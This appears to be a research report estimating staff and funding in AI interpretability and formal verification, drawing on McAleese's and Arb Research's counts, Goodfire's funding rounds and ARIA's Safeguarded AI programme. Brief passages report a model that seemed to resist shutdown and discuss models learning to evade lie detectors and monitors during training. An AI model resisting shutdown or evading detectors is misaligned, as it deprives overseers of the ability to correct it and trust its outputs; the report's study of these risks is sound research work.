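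Most of the uncertainty comes from the verification side. The highest ratio is about 24 times the lowest because the range for guaranteed safe AI spans a factor of 10, while the range for interpretability spans a factor of only 2.4. Narrowing the guaranteed safe AI range of 10 to 100 would therefore reveal more about the ratio than refining all 14 interpretability estimates. The interpretability range may also be too wide, since the total would be as low as 384 or as high as 934 only if all the guesses were wrong in the same direction. That could happen, though, because the same small team made them, presumably with the same habits.

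The ratio shrinks when both groups are defined narrowly. Guaranteed safe AI belongs to the narrow group of verification work, so it should be compared with the narrow group in interpretability, the people who try to identify a network's computations. Reverse engineering, sparse coding and causal abstractions are the agendas closest to that description. Together they have 160 to 330 FTEs, which gives a ratio between 1.6 and 33, with a middle value of about 7. Choosing those three agendas is a judgement call, and not everyone working on sparse coding would fit the narrow definition. Still, much of the apparent gap of 19 comes from comparing a broad field with a single agenda.

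The lists of papers provide a weak check. Arb Research links 202 outputs under the 14 interpretability agendas and five under guaranteed safe AI, a ratio of about 40 to 1. If verification researchers published at the same rate per person as interpretability researchers, five outputs would correspond to about 15 people, near the bottom of the range. But Arb Research found papers partly by searching for terms such as "AI safety" and "AI alignment", so it could easily have missed verification papers that used none of them. Verification researchers may also spend more of their time on software and proofs that never become papers.

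### Where the ranges come from

Arb Research doesn't explain how it estimated its FTE ranges, or whether "10–50" is meant as a confidence interval, a rough order of magnitude or a lower and upper bound. The review's methods section and the *Methodology* page on its website both describe the search for papers, in which the team collected more than 3,000 links, used language models to filter and sort them, went through the results by hand and divided about 70 agendas among its members.

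The numbers look like order-of-magnitude estimates, since three of the 14 agendas share the range 10–50 and another three share 30–60. That would fit the effort involved, because Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and describes its team as non-specialists in almost all of the work. Budgets for such reviews are also small. Open Philanthropy's *Arb Research Shallow Review of AI Safety Research* records a $5,000 grant to update the 2023 edition.

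Arb Research asked ten friends in AI safety to review the whole draft and 50 technical researchers to skim the parts they knew. Some of these reviewers may well have corrected a range, but no one outside the team can tell which ranges changed. After publication, a commenter from the company AE Studio pointed out that the three papers listed for its agenda had invented titles, apparently written by a language model, though the links led to real work. Arb Research now lists the correct titles. Invented titles are easy to catch because researchers know their own papers, but a wrong FTE range would look no different from a right one.

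The ranges still have some value, because people who have just read 800 papers and posts have some sense of which agendas are crowded. Their ordering of the agendas is probably more reliable than their numbers. But the range of 10 to 100 should be given about as much weight as an informed acquaintance's guess.

### Counting the same people twice

Adding up headcounts across agendas risks counting people more than once, because researchers work on more than one agenda. Arb Research states in *Methodology* that people and work can appear under several agendas. Neel Nanda, for example, is listed under lie detectors, model diffing, monitoring concepts, pragmatic interpretability and other interpretability.

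This inflates the sum only if the ranges are headcounts rather than true FTEs. A researcher who splits the year equally among five agendas adds 0.2 FTE to each, for a total of one. If Arb Research counted heads instead, the same researcher adds one to each agenda and five to the total. Arb Research uses the term FTE throughout the review but doesn't explain how it got the numbers, so it could have counted either way.

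The entries for "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" look like double counting, because both have a range of 30 to 60 and list the same ten names in the same order. The names include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, neither of whom is likely to be a full-time interpretability researcher. If the two entries describe one group of people, the sum falls to between 354 and 874, and the middle ratio to guaranteed safe AI falls from 19 to 18.

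That is a small correction, and even a large one wouldn't change the order of the fields. If half of the 599 were repeats, 300 people would remain and the ratio would still be about 9. The overlap seems smaller than that, since only about nine of the roughly 190 distinct outputs appear under two or more interpretability agendas. People probably overlap more than papers do, because one person can write separate papers on steering and lie detectors.

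Double counting inflates the interpretability count much more than the verification count, which comes from one agenda, so correcting for it narrows the gap between the fields. The correction matters more for judging whether interpretability has few people than for comparing the fields, because 300 people and 600 people could lead to different answers.

### Why the two surveys disagree

Arb Research's midpoint of 599 FTEs for interpretability is about five times McAleese's 122, and almost equal to his figure for all technical AI safety. Double counting could explain a gap that large only if about four-fifths of Arb Research's total were repeats.

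Universities probably account for much of the rest. McAleese counts people at organisations he could identify as working on AI safety, so his table omits a doctoral student who studies sparse coding in an ordinary computer science department. It lists only two academic groups under interpretability, Max Tegmark's and David Bau's, with 17 FTEs between them. Arb Research starts from papers, so it includes authors wherever they work, and it names academic groups among the funders of seven of the 14 agendas.

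The surveys may also differ in how they treat part-time work. McAleese counts teams that work full-time on safety or interpretability and leaves out people who do so occasionally. If 100 engineers at a lab each spent a fifth of their time on interpretability, they would contribute 20 FTEs of work but add nothing to a count of full-time teams. A count based on papers could include all 100 if their names appeared on a paper.

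So 122 is best read as the number of people at dedicated organisations and Anthropic, and 384 to 934 as a rough range for everyone doing safety-related interpretability research, with some people counted more than once. The first figure is more useful to a job-seeker who wants to know how many employers there are. The second is closer to what the $1/R$ rule needs, because a university student who solves a problem leaves one fewer for everyone else, just as a Goodfire employee does.

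### Is the real number twice as high?

Most of the readers who questioned McAleese's recent figures thought they were too low. One was surprised by how few people he counted at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another believed that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people, against the 30 in the table. McAleese answered that he had worked partly from the labs' published research agendas and papers, that he might be underestimating companies that had grown fast, and that part-time contributors could add a lot. Arb Research's lists of "some names" at each lab support the readers' view. They name 29 people at Google DeepMind and 17 at OpenAI, where McAleese counts 30 and 15 in total. A few of those people work on policy or security, but lists that are deliberately incomplete should still be well below his totals.

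A reader made a more general criticism based on McAleese's own revisions. In 2022, McAleese estimated 300 FTEs in technical AI safety and 100 in non-technical work, and his model at the time showed fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016. His 2025 version shows more than 100 for that year. The reader suggested that each new count finds long-standing groups that the earlier count missed. If this pattern continues, today's total will also look too low in a few years. The reader estimated the current undercount at 50 to 100%.

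The reasoning is good, but McAleese's reply removes much of the evidence for it. He had added organisations to the list, as the reader supposed, but he had also changed how he estimated their past sizes. In the 2022 model, an organisation starts with one person and grows linearly to its present size. In the 2025 model, it has its present size from the day it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety staff in 2010, when it had only just started. Another reader, who remembered the field in 2015, thought it had at most 30 people then, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high.

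Both assumptions are easy to apply to the 2025 table, and the results can be set against what people estimated by other means.

| Year | Present size from the start | Straight-line growth from one person | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 56 | 25 | At most 30 (a reader's memory) |
| 2016 | 108 | 34 | Under 50 (McAleese's 2022 model) |
| 2022 | 386 | 158 | About 300 (McAleese's count that year) |

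Under the old assumption, the longer list of organisations gives 34 people for 2016, which is in line with the earlier "under 50". The jump to 108 therefore comes from the change of model, and can't show how many people McAleese is missing today. For 2022, the straight-line assumption gives barely half of what he counted at the time, and the other assumption gives too many. Organisations apparently grow fast in their first years and then slow down, which neither model allows for.

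An undercount of 50 to 100% is still plausible, but the better reasons to believe it are the low figures for the labs, the part-time contributors and the missing university researchers. If McAleese's count is short by that much, technical AI safety had roughly 900 to 1,200 FTEs in 2025. The effect on neglectedness depends on who the missing people are. If they are spread evenly over all categories, every share and every ratio between fields stays the same, but the value of one more person, $k/R$, falls by a third to a half in every field. If they are mostly at labs and universities that do a lot of interpretability, its share goes up. Doubling the 122 gives 244, still well below the low end of Arb Research's range.

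### Growth since the counts

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to his figures and found that technical AI safety staff had grown by 21% a year. His figures give organisations their present size from the start, which makes the early field look too big and growth look too slow. On the same assumption, the figures in the table grow by an average of 27% a year between 2015 and 2025, compared with 37% if organisations grew in a straight line. The fitted rate is lower than 27% because it also covers the slow years from 2010. Comparing the 300 people McAleese counted in 2022 with the 604 he counted in 2025 avoids the assumption and gives 26% a year, although some of that increase comes from searching harder. Arb Research puts the field's growth at around 20% a year. Its own lists went from about 300 links in 2024 to 800 in 2025, but some of that increase also comes from searching harder.

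The uncertainty affects at least one conclusion people have drawn. A reader of McAleese's post estimated that research on making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40% a year and inferred that safety research was falling behind. That is true if safety research is growing by 21% a year, but if it is growing by 37%, it is keeping pace.

By December 2026, McAleese's count was 15 months old. If growth had continued at 21 to 26% a year, the total would have risen from 604 people to between 770 and 810, but interpretability may have grown faster or slower than the rest.

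The most recent count suggests that interpretability grew more slowly than the rest of AI safety, at least until 2025, though it covers papers rather than people. Silva and Oduro found that "interpretability and understanding" made up 55.9% of AI safety conference papers in 2020 and 32.5% in 2025. Over the same period, AI safety's share of all papers at the ten conferences they covered rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. Combining these shares with the number of papers accepted each year gives about 19 interpretability papers in 2020 and about 420 in 2025, so the field became far more crowded even as its share of safety research fell.

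Paper counts are an imperfect measure of staff numbers. Interpretability made up 32.5% of papers in 2025 but only 20% of McAleese's FTEs, perhaps because academics, whom his list mostly misses, need to publish at conferences and many people at the labs don't. Interpretability's 2020 share is also based on only 34 safety papers, and five more on other subjects would have taken it below 50%, so the direction of the change since then is more reliable than its size.

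### Checklist for a new count

1. **Choose a date and a boundary before collecting names.**
2. **List people, not organisations or agendas.** Each person appears once, with fractions of their working time next to each project. The fractions can add up to less than one but never to more.
3. **Search in two ways.** Start one list from organisations and the other from the authors of recent papers, including authors in university departments and companies that never use the words "AI safety".
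4. **Use the overlap to estimate who is missing.** If one list has 100 people, the other has 80 and 40 are on both, then the first list caught half of the second, which suggests about 200 people in total. Well-known researchers tend to be on both lists, so the real number is probably higher.
5. **Replace impressions with records where possible.** *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) estimates the number of machine learning researchers at consulting firms from LinkedIn résumés, after first drawing up a systematic sample of firms. The same approach would work for AI safety groups, with an email to each one asking how its staff divide their time.
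6. **Give every estimate a range and a source,** such as "team page, 14 names, two of them part-time", and state what the range means.
7. **Add up the rows again before publishing,** and show the result with the largest doubtful organisation both in and out.
8. **Measure growth by recounting an earlier year under the same rules.** Old team pages in web archives show who worked where, so there is no need to assume how an organisation grew.

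## Counting interpretability staff and money inside companies

The two surveys don't make clear how many people work on interpretability inside companies. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, don't publish the size of their interpretability teams. Start-ups announce how much they have raised, but rarely how much they spend. Outsiders have to estimate team sizes and spending from indirect evidence.

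### Evidence about a team's size

A count can start with company team pages. Small companies often list every employee on them, but frontier labs name at most a few teams and their leaders. Even a complete list of an interpretability team would miss people who do interpretability research on other teams. For example, Arb Research lists Jack Lindsey as head of Anthropic's "Model Psychiatry" team, which is separate from its interpretability team, but Lindsey is also first author of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, one of the company's main interpretability papers.

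Counting everyone on an interpretability team can also overstate the total, because some of the team's work may fail the method test. In the interview with Wiblin, Neel Nanda described how his interpretability team at Google DeepMind investigated a model that seemed to resist being shut down. The researchers began by reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused. It had been told to finish some maths problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing them. When the researchers added that allowing the shutdown mattered more, the resistance disappeared, so they ended the project without looking inside the network.

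Author lists are better evidence of team size when one paper involves most of a team, including engineers. They miss anyone who was busy with another project or joined later, and they include interns and outside collaborators. Combining author lists from a year's papers picks up the missing staff but also adds more interns and collaborators. Neither method works for unpublished research.

Job advertisements show whether a team is trying to grow, not how large it is. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, had 25 openings in July 2026 according to the job tracker TrueUp, and 29 in November according to the job board Simplify. Twenty-five openings would mean about 100 hires a year if Goodfire fills each post in three months, but only 25 if it takes a year. One advertisement can also cover several hires, or stay up permanently in case someone good applies.

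An interpretability team's lead is the person most likely to know how many people are on the team, and can state the number directly. But leads tend to give round figures in talks and interviews, and they seldom explain whom they include.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Anthropic probably has the largest interpretability team of the three. *Circuit Tracing*, its March 2025 paper on following a computation through a language model, has 27 authors. McAleese's September 2025 count of 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic therefore looks too low, because if 27 of them worked on interpretability, only 13 would remain for the dozen other safety teams that Arb Research lists. A range of 25 to 50 interpretability staff seems reasonable for 2025, with the upper end allowing for new hires and people on teams such as Lindsey's.

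Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of seven safety teams there, is smaller. Its March 2025 progress update has eight authors, one of whom, Rohin Shah, oversees safety research more broadly. Some people outside the team also work on model internals, for example on steering, so 7 to 15 people is a fair range.

OpenAI is the hardest to estimate. In late 2025, its Safety Systems division had six groups, including one for interpretability, and planned a seventh. Counting authors doesn't help much because, as Arb Research notes, OpenAI's paper on the internal features behind misaligned behaviour "had a distinct author list". The table's range of 5 to 20 is little more than a guess.

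| Lab | Main evidence | Interpretability staff in 2025 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27 authors on one paper, March 2025 | 25–50 |
| Google DeepMind | Eight authors on a team update, March 2025 | 7–15 |
| OpenAI | One of six groups in a safety division, late 2025 | 5–20 |
| **Sum** | | **37–85** |

If these teams grew after September 2025 at the 21 to 26% a year estimated for technical AI safety as a whole, they had roughly 50 to 110 people in total by December 2026. They may have grown faster, since the labs have been expanding quickly.

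None of the three companies publishes an interpretability budget, but we can roughly estimate Google DeepMind's. Arb Research puts DeepMind's reported spending for 2024 at £1.3 billion, which leaves out most of the real cost, such as the computing for Google's Gemini models. It also estimates that under 3% of DeepMind's staff work on safety. If safety gets the same share of the money, it receives at most £39 million. Splitting that equally between seven teams would give interpretability £5.6 million, or between £370,000 and £800,000 for each of its 7 to 15 people.

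About $0.5 million to $1 million per person is a believable cost for salaries and overheads at a frontier lab, which is some reassurance that the headcount isn't wildly wrong. At that rate, the 37 to 85 people at all three labs would cost between $20 million and $85 million a year. Computing could add a lot to this, because researchers have to run a large model to study it.

### From a handful of researchers to hundreds

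In July 2025, Wiblin said mechanistic interpretability had grown from "a handful of researchers five years ago to hundreds today". Nanda put the number at "a couple of hundred people". That is more than McAleese's 122, but it is consistent with the combined 160 to 330 FTEs in Arb Research's three most mechanistic agendas.

If "a handful" means 5 to 10 people and "a couple of hundred" means 200, the field grew 20- to 40-fold in five years, or 82 to 109% a year. The number of interpretability papers at conferences grew at a similar rate. Silva and Oduro's data imply a 22-fold increase between 2020 and 2025, though they used a broader definition of the field.

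The same figures give an estimate of all the effort that had gone into the field by then. If a field grows at a steady percentage rate from $R_0$ to $R_1$ people over $T$ years, the total number of person-years is

$$\frac{(R_1 - R_0)\,T}{\ln(R_1/R_0)}.$$

Starting from 10 people gives about 320 person-years, and starting from 5 gives about 260. This accumulated effort is the $R$ in Cotton-Barratt's model. In mid-2025, mechanistic interpretability had 200 people, but its accumulated work equaled only one to two years of effort at that size. Roughly half of that work was done in the last of the five years, so the easy problems were probably disappearing fast.

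Interpretability also grew outside the labs. Nanda pointed out that anyone with a good open model could have done the shutdown study, so even an accurate count of lab teams covers only part of the field.

### Goodfire's funding and staff

Goodfire is the largest interpretability start-up in McAleese's table. It was less than a year old when it announced its second funding round.

| Date | Round | Amount | Lead investor |
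|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Seed | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners |
| April 2025 | Series A | $50 million | Menlo Ventures |
| February 2026 | Series B | $150 million | B Capital |
| **Total** | | **$207 million** | |

Anthropic invested in Goodfire's second funding round. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. Goodfire raised the money for research and for Ember, a platform that lets customers inspect and change what happens inside a model.

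Goodfire's third funding round valued the company at $1.25 billion. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* thanks a longer list of investors, including Salesforce Ventures and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The list doesn't name Anthropic, but it ends with "and others".

Goodfire had apparently raised no further round by November 2026, when Simplify still listed its total funding as $207 million. That month, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* described several conversations between Goodfire and OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman. The conversations took place while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches over the summer. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire reportedly turned the offer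 down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways.

Goodfire's current staff number is uncertain. McAleese counted 29 people in September 2025, and Simplify now lists the company as having 51 to 200 employees. Job sites use standard ranges like this, so neither end is an estimate of Goodfire's size. The range's geometric midpoint, about 100, is a plausible working figure. To grow from 29 to 100 people in 14 months, Goodfire would have had to add five a month. With 25 to 29 posts open at any time, it could do that by filling each one in five or six months.

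Some of those people already worked in the field. Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, previously led a research team at Google DeepMind, and the company describes its staff as coming from frontier labs and top universities. An interpretability researcher who moves from a lab to Goodfire adds to its headcount without enlarging the field, so adding Goodfire's latest headcount to an old count of the labs will count some people twice.

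### Why a valuation is not spending

The $1.25 billion valuation is the value of all Goodfire's shares at the price investors paid for the new ones. If it includes the $150 million they invested, as valuations announced with a funding round often do, they bought 12% of the company. The other $1.1 billion mostly reflects what investors think of Goodfire's prospects, and the company can't spend it on hiring researchers.

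If OpenAI had completed its abandoned $5 billion purchase of Goodfire, the money would have gone to Goodfire's shareholders, and the same researchers would have had a new employer. The company's price would have risen fourfold in nine months while the number of people working on interpretability stayed the same.

Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation is six times the $207 million it has raised in total, so mistaking the valuation for spending can noticeably distort a neglectedness score. On 80,000 Hours' scale, a tenfold increase in spending lowers the score by two points, and a sixfold overstatement lowers it by about 1.6. The $207 million is also a committed sum rather than an annual flow, so yearly spending has to be estimated separately.

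Anthropic's investment in Goodfire can also be counted twice. Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic spends $40 million a year on its own interpretability team and put $5 million into Goodfire's second round. Recording $45 million as Anthropic's support for interpretability and then adding the full $50 million round gives $95 million. The true total is $90 million, because the $5 million is in both entries. Goodfire didn't publish the size of Anthropic's stake, so the overlap can't be subtracted afterwards. It is easier to count money only at the organisation that spends it on research. The $5 million would then be counted under Goodfire, and Anthropic's entry would cover only its own team.

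The same rule applies to payments between companies. If a lab hires Goodfire to study a model, the fee is a cost for the lab and income for Goodfire, but it pays for only one set of researchers.

### How much of Goodfire's work is safety work?

Goodfire describes two main uses for its platform, which it now calls a "model design environment". They are scientific discovery and what the company calls intentional design, which means using a model's internals to debug it, reshape its behaviour and monitor it once customers are using it. Goodfire also does basic research, and it describes alignment, meaning the ability to specify precisely how an AI behaves, as part of its mission.

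Scientific discovery is the easiest to classify. Prima Mente, a health start-up, trained a model to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. According to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026), Goodfire's researchers found that the model relied mainly on the length of the fragments, which the existing literature had not linked to the diagnosis. Goodfire calls this the first major finding in natural science from reverse-engineering a large model of this kind. The project passes the method test, but its purpose was to learn about a disease, so it belongs only inside the wide boundary, as does Goodfire's more recent work on scoring 4.2 million human genetic variants.

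Goodfire's basic research mostly falls inside the narrower boundaries, if the company's account of its motives is right. SiliconANGLE describes one of its methods, SPD, which removes components of a model one by one to see which of them affect the output. This fits the narrow boundary because it is an attempt to identify computations by intervening. The research also attracts commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that during the talks, Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI.

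Commercial and safety aims are hardest to separate in intentional design. Goodfire used interpretability in training to halve the rate at which a language model hallucinated, or stated falsehoods as facts. A bank would pay for that because errors are expensive, while someone worried about advanced AI would value it as practice in changing one specific behaviour without disturbing the rest. The researchers do the same work in either case, and asking them for their main reason might not settle how to classify it, because they can sincerely hold both.

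### The dispute over training with interpretability

Some safety researchers object to this use of interpretability altogether. Suppose a detector reads a model's activations and catches 90 of every 100 false statements. If training penalises the statements it catches, the model can improve its score by making fewer false statements or by making them in a form the detector misses. In the second case, the detector's results will show an improvement that hasn't happened, and the researchers will have lost a tool they could have used to check the finished model.

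Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave studied a version of this problem in a 2025 paper that Arb Research lists, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They found that this training could lead to either honesty or evasion, and that honesty was more likely when the detector caught more of the lies. Nanda has a similar worry about models' written reasoning. In the interview with Wiblin, he called the ability to monitor it "very fragile" and warned against doing anything that would destroy it.

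Goodfire defends the practice by arguing that ordinary training is worse. Developers feed a model data and watch a few measures of performance, mostly without knowing what it is learning or why. Feedback based on the model's internals could show which parts of a response were wrong and change only the parts of the network responsible. Developers could also keep some detectors out of training and use them only for checking, although a model that learned to evade one detector might evade similar ones. The disagreement is over whether a model would learn honesty or evasion first during training, and the answer could well differ between a small model that gets facts wrong and a very capable one that has something to hide.

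This dispute matters less for a headcount than it might seem. People who train models with interpretability tools still pass the method test, and those who do it to make AI safer pass the motive test even if they are mistaken. The objection concerns $k$, not $R$, and $k$ could be negative if the critics are right.

### Goodfire as an assessor of OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside groups that would examine its models and safeguards. Goodfire's role differs from the others'. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI describes the aim as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment" and says the work is mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, but is glad OpenAI is getting more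 help with interpretability.

Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the programme's outside assessors had very narrow access, and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Monitoring a frontier training run for misaligned behaviour counts as safety-motivated interpretability, whoever reads the results. It probably occupies few people. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the size of Goodfire's team, but Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, or two FTEs over a year. If Goodfire's team also amounts to two FTEs, it would be 2% of a staff of 100. The count should include Goodfire's researchers once, under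 Goodfire, even though they work in OpenAI's offices.

### The count with 100%, 50% and 20% of Goodfire included

Goodfire doesn't publish how its staff divide their time, so the shares in the next table are assumptions. The last column replaces McAleese's 29 Goodfire staff with the new figure and leaves the other 93 people in his interpretability category unchanged. The count of 93 dates from September 2025, so the column shows only how much the Goodfire figure affects the total and isn't an up-to-date count.

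| Share counted (assumed) | If Goodfire has 51 staff | If it has 100 | If it has 200 | Interpretability total with 100 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 100 | 200 | 193 |
| 50% | 26 | 50 | 100 | 143 |
| 20% | 10 | 20 | 40 | 113 |

If Goodfire has 100 staff, moving from the lowest share to the highest raises the total by 71%. By the $1/R$ rule, one more person would then do only about three-fifths as much good. If Goodfire's size is also uncertain, the total can be anywhere from 103 to 293. How this one company is counted could therefore change the estimated value of a newcomer by a factor of almost three, a larger effect than McAleese's choice of label has for any of the frontier labs.

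The right share of Goodfire's staff to count depends on the boundary. Counting everyone is closest to correct at the wide boundary, where motives don't matter, but even that count should exclude sales and office staff. The 20% figure fits a boundary that includes only projects plainly aimed at risks from advanced AI, such as the work at OpenAI and some of the basic research. For the middle boundary, 50% seems the best guess, since it excludes scientific discovery and staff who do no research but includes much of the rest. Goodfire's recent products give some reason to go lower. Simplify mentions an October 2026 launch with Baseten, a company that runs AI models for businesses, and such work is likely to employ more people as Goodfire grows.

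A job-seeker may want to count a higher share of a company's interpretability staff and money, because if Goodfire's engineers solve a problem for a hospital and publish the method, the problem is also solved for safety researchers.

### Smaller groups

Transluce is a nonprofit with 15 staff in McAleese's table, of whom perhaps three work on interpretability. It is also one of four assessors in a six-week OpenAI pilot starting in December 2026. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. They will be able to read models' raw written reasoning, but this is evaluation work and doesn't add to the interpretability count. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI will cover the computing and provide workspace. A count of grants and salaries would miss this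 support.

Guide Labs, a company, builds models meant to be interpretable from the start. Tilde, also a company, uses interpretability to understand and improve models. Both therefore raise the same question about motives as Goodfire. Simplex, a small research group, uses ideas from physics to predict what shapes a model's activations should form. Timaeus, a nonprofit, studies how structure develops inside a network during training.

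The smaller groups change the total very little. McAleese's interpretability category includes six organisations besides Anthropic, Goodfire, Transluce and David Bau's university group, and together those six have 26 people. Counting 50% of Goodfire's staff instead of 20% would change the total by more than that.

Nonprofits are easier to check than companies. In the United States, the larger ones have to file a public tax return each year that gives their total expenses and number of employees. The returns often appear more than a year after the money was spent, but unlike funding announcements, they give actual annual spending. Much of a nonprofit's income comes from grants, however, so adding its expenses to the grants it received would count the same money twice.

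## Counting the formal verification community

Most safety-motivated work on formal verification happens in small groups at universities, nonprofits and start-ups. ARIA funds a large part of it through its Safeguarded AI programme, so a count can start with the people that programme supports. It can then add other groups that use verification for AI safety, and finally the much larger number of verification specialists who work on something else.

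### How ARIA's programme changed

Safeguarded AI has a budget of £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Its first director was David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple argued that developers can't certify very capable systems by testing alone, because such systems can reach situations that no tester has thought of. One of his examples was Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player of the board game Go, who learned to beat programs stronger than AlphaGo because they fail to detect when an opponent is about to capture a ring of their stones.

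Under the original plan, academic teams would design a formal language for world models, specifications and proofs. A nonprofit would receive £18 million to train AI systems to work in that language, and a third set of teams would use those systems in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. If the plan worked, businesses could use powerful AI through a gatekeeper with a mathematical guarantee about risk.

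AI then improved faster than ARIA had expected, which undermined two of the three parts. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained the first change. Each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected, so he thought ordinary models would soon have many of the skills that the £18 million would have paid for. He already thought ARIA would probably turn down every applicant, and ARIA cancelled the call shortly before applications closed.

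ARIA also dropped the second round of funding for applications. The gatekeeper was supposed to be a much safer way to use AI than an ordinary chatbot, but it reduces risk only if people can't get an equally dangerous model without a gatekeeper. According to Ammann, AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that risky models "might not be made openly available".

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Under the second version of the thesis, from May 2026, teams build tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce software, hardware designs and scientific models with proofs attached. They will try the tools on cybersecurity first. The programme's main focus has changed from proving that an AI system's actions carry an acceptable risk to proving that what AI systems make works as specified.

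| Part of the programme | What the teams do | Teams | Money announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Design languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates | 22, of which 15 are still active | £3.5 million |
| Infrastructure and interaction | Build software to store and check proofs, and to help people review them | 3–6 expected | £14.2 million |
| Sociotechnical integration | Study law, governance and ways to agree on specifications | 6 | – |
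| First-round applications | Work towards guarantees in areas such as drug supply chains | 9 | – |
| Cybersecurity | Build security-critical software and hardware with machine-checked proofs | 8 | £22 million |

The figures come from several announcements. ARIA (2024) reports £3.5 million for the first call, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* reports £14.2 million for infrastructure and interaction. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) is the source for the nine first-round application teams, and Ammann lists the theory projects.

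The three sums add up to £39.7 million, or £57.7 million with the £18 million that ARIA moved from machine learning to tools. The larger figure would leave only £1.3 million of the £59 million total for the other 15 teams and ARIA's own costs. That is too little, so some of the sums must overlap or the total must have grown. The £59 million is therefore the safer figure for the whole programme, and adding the individual calls to it would risk counting the same money twice.

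### Why ARIA is more than one person

McAleese's figure of one FTE for ARIA is low even for the agency's own staff, since Ammann names five people on the programme team, two of them in support roles. It also leaves out everyone the agency funds. The 22 theory projects have 25 named leaders, most of whom work for universities, including Oxford, York and Pisa. A list of AI safety organisations misses these academics because a computer science department isn't recognisable as an AI safety organisation.

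Funding is a better guide to the number of FTEs than the count of 25 leaders, because professors have other work and usually hire someone to do much of the research. If the first call's £3.5 million covered all 22 projects, they got about £159,000 each on average, enough to employ one researcher for about a year. ARIA may have given the 15 active projects more since then, so 0.5 to 2 FTEs per active project is a reasonable guess.

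The cybersecurity projects are much bigger, averaging £2.75 million each. That is near the bottom of the range of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team that Innovate UK Business Connect lists for the current call. At £250,000 a year per person, £2.75 million would pay 11 people for a year. Some of the money will go on computing, so 5 to 10 people per project seems about right.

| Part | Basis for the estimate | FTEs |
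|---|---|---|
| Theory | 15 active projects with 0.5–2 FTEs each | 8–30 |
| Infrastructure and interaction | £14.2 million over two and a half years, at £150,000–£250,000 per FTE | 23–38 |
| Cybersecurity | Eight projects with 5–10 FTEs each | 40–80 |
| ARIA's own technical staff | Five people named, at most three in technical roles | 1–3 |
| **Sum** | | **72–151** |

As a check, the total budget of £59 million, spread evenly over three and a half years, is £16.9 million a year, which would pay for 67 to 112 people at the same cost per FTE. The upper end of the table is higher, but spending was probably lower in the early years than it is now.

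The table leaves out the nine first-round application teams, which may have finished, and the six sociotechnical teams, which mostly study law and governance. But Ammann lists one sociotechnical project on verifying that an AI system is safe without revealing private information. Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham co-leads it and also leads a theory project, so adding up team leaders would count him twice.

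Most of these people fall within the middle boundary for formal verification (all safety-motivated work towards proofs) but outside the narrow one (proofs about how an AI system behaves). The theory projects are the most likely to fall within the narrow boundary. For example, Alessandro Abate's team at Oxford works on formal certification of AI agents. One or two of the cybersecurity projects may also qualify, since ARIA describes their targets as ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. The programme therefore funds roughly 10 to 50 people within the narrow boundary. The cancelled £18 million would have gone almost entirely to narrow work, so ARIA's change of plan enlarged the field under the middle definition but probably shrank it under the narrow one.

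These estimates are compatible with Arb Research's range of 10 to 100 FTEs for guaranteed safe AI. Without the cybersecurity projects, ARIA's programme has 32 to 71 people. Arb Research explicitly excludes automated cybersecurity from its review, so the review's next edition could omit more than half of the people ARIA funds.

### Other safety-motivated groups

Reliable staff numbers are scarce for the groups outside ARIA's programme, and the last column of this table is mostly guesswork.

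| Group | Evidence of size | FTEs on verification |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial AI Foundation | About a dozen authors, some of them from MIT, on a 2025 benchmark | 5–15 |
| Theorem | Shares a paper with Anthropic that has 15 authors, October 2026 | 5–15 |
| Atlas Computing | Small nonprofit, founded in 2023 | 2–6 |
| LawZero | 10 FTEs in McAleese's count, September 2025 | 0–10 |
| Max Tegmark's group at MIT | 5 FTEs in McAleese's count, September 2025 | 1–3 |
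| **Sum** | | **13–49** |

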